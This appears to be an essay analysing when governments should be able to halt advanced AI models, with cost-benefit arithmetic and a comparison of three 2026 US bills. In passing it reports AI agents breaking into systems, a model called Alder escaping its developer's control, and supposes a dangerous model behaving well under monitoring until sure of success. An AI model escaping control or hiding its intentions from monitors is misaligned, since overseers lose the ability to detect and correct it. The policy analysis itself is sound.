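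Each of the three steps is doubtful. Developers' monitors miss some misconduct, and a model able to plan well enough to be truly dangerous might behave well until it was confident of succeeding. The warnings would then come mostly from models too weak or too careless to hide their intentions. People can also be slow to believe a warning. Anthropic, for example, took six weeks to stop describing its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures.

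Companies have acted faster than Congress. OpenAI paused some training within weeks of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. Members of the House introduced bills within days, but none has become law.

Supporters of behavioural triggers can reply that officials don't have to wait for a disaster if the law lets them respond to near misses and test results, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. This is a good answer for loss of control if legislators define incidents broadly enough to include escapes that do no damage. It is much weaker for misuse, because a perfectly obedient Alder would have been just as useful to the gang that attacked the hospital.

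### What it costs to act early

The most obvious drawback of acting before harm is that people wait longer for the benefits. In an essay from June, Amodei conceded that regulation can directly reduce a product's benefits and indirectly discourage innovation. Suppose the model in the $1 trillion example would bring its users $20 billion a year, and the precaution delayed it by three months. The delay would cost $5 billion, turning the net gain of $3 billion into a loss of $2 billion. The precaution would be worth taking only if the delay were shorter than about eight weeks. The lost benefits could include lives saved, if doctors would have used the model to diagnose patients, or better security, if hospital engineers would have used it to repair their systems.

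Early action also restricts harmless users and systems. The June export controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. An American student using Fable 5 for homework lost access because of a flaw she would never have exploited. The department lifted the controls later that month.

When dangerous models are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose officials examine 100 models, 2 of which are dangerous, with a test that catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of harmless ones. On average they would stop 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones. If stopping a harmless model costs society $1 billion, the false alarms cost $9.8 billion. Stopping the dangerous models avoids $18 billion in expected losses if each had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion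 catastrophe, but only $1.8 billion if the chance was 0.1%. Nobody can yet measure such chances well enough to know which figure is more accurate.

A rule can also rest on a mistaken forecast. Amodei acknowledges in his June essay that regulators often lack the information they need. If they had to choose between two $2 billion precautions, only one of which works, and picked at random, the expected benefit would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, leaving a net gain of $0.5 billion. If their chance of choosing correctly were below 40%, they would do better to require neither. A useless rule can also last, because companies that have paid to comply with it may defend it to keep out competitors. False alarms also make people less likely to believe a real warning later.

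Governments can limit the damage from mistaken forecasts by creating emergency powers early and using them only when there is evidence. Lieu, the Democratic congressman behind the AI Kill Switch Act, argues, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." He wants the government to have options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. A law that sets out who may act and how a company can object requires much less forecasting than one that prescribes particular safeguards.

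Some of the bill's supporters even argue that early controls would speed up AI. In a press release from Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network predicts that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. That is plausible for cautious buyers such as hospitals, but Beall gives no figures. If the benefit were large, most developers would presumably build such controls without a law.

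### When three proposals would let officials intervene

Three American proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a model, but at different moments and on different evidence. None has become law.

| Proposal | Evidence needed to stop a model | Who decides | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | That the model is unsafe, in a sense not yet settled | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | No published text; talks had stalled by late September |
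| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Leaked in October; Anthropic has promised revisions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident, such as loss of control | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House in July |

The Senate draft would allow the earliest action. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 11 September that the draft would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. In tort law, courts usually examine whether someone met a duty of care after an injury. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported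 that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps. The developer would then have to produce evidence before anyone was hurt. If capability tests counted as evidence that a model was unsafe, officials could block Alder as soon as its testers reported what it could do.

Negotiators had not yet settled how much power the government would have. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute over who would run the safety tests. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Senator Ted Cruz said the committee in charge, which he chairs, could not take up the bill until the weeks between the November election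 and the new Congress.

Anthropic's draft is much more restrictive. Amodei had called in June for mandatory testing, a position Axios summarised in the headline *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the department would then have to make its own case to a judge.

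Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

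There is a reasonable argument for involving a judge. The government imposed the June export controls and lifted them within weeks, and a company in that position would want someone independent to examine the evidence. The FRONTIER Act offers less protection because it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before any court hearing. But requiring the risk to be "imminent" is a serious obstacle in cases of misuse. Officials may be able to prove that a model could help someone make a biological weapon but not know of anyone who is about to try. A judge could then accept all their evidence about the model's abilities and still find that the risk was not imminent.

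Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the part of the draft bill that overrides state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

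The AI Kill Switch Act would allow intervention only after an incident, but not necessarily a harmful one. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists two triggers, either a loss-of-control event or unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A federal cybersecurity agency would write the detailed rules on which incidents count. Under a broad definition, Alder's harmless escape could justify an order to restrict it. The hospital attack probably could not, even if 10 patients had died, because Alder did what its user intended. The bill is therefore much better suited to loss of control than to misuse.

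The bill would also apply to few companies. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, it covers developers that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million. These developers would need to have a way to slow down or shut off the model in place before any emergency, and could face fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day, so for the largest developers the fine could be smaller than the revenue they would lose by obeying. As drafted, the bill does not cover models with downloadable weights.
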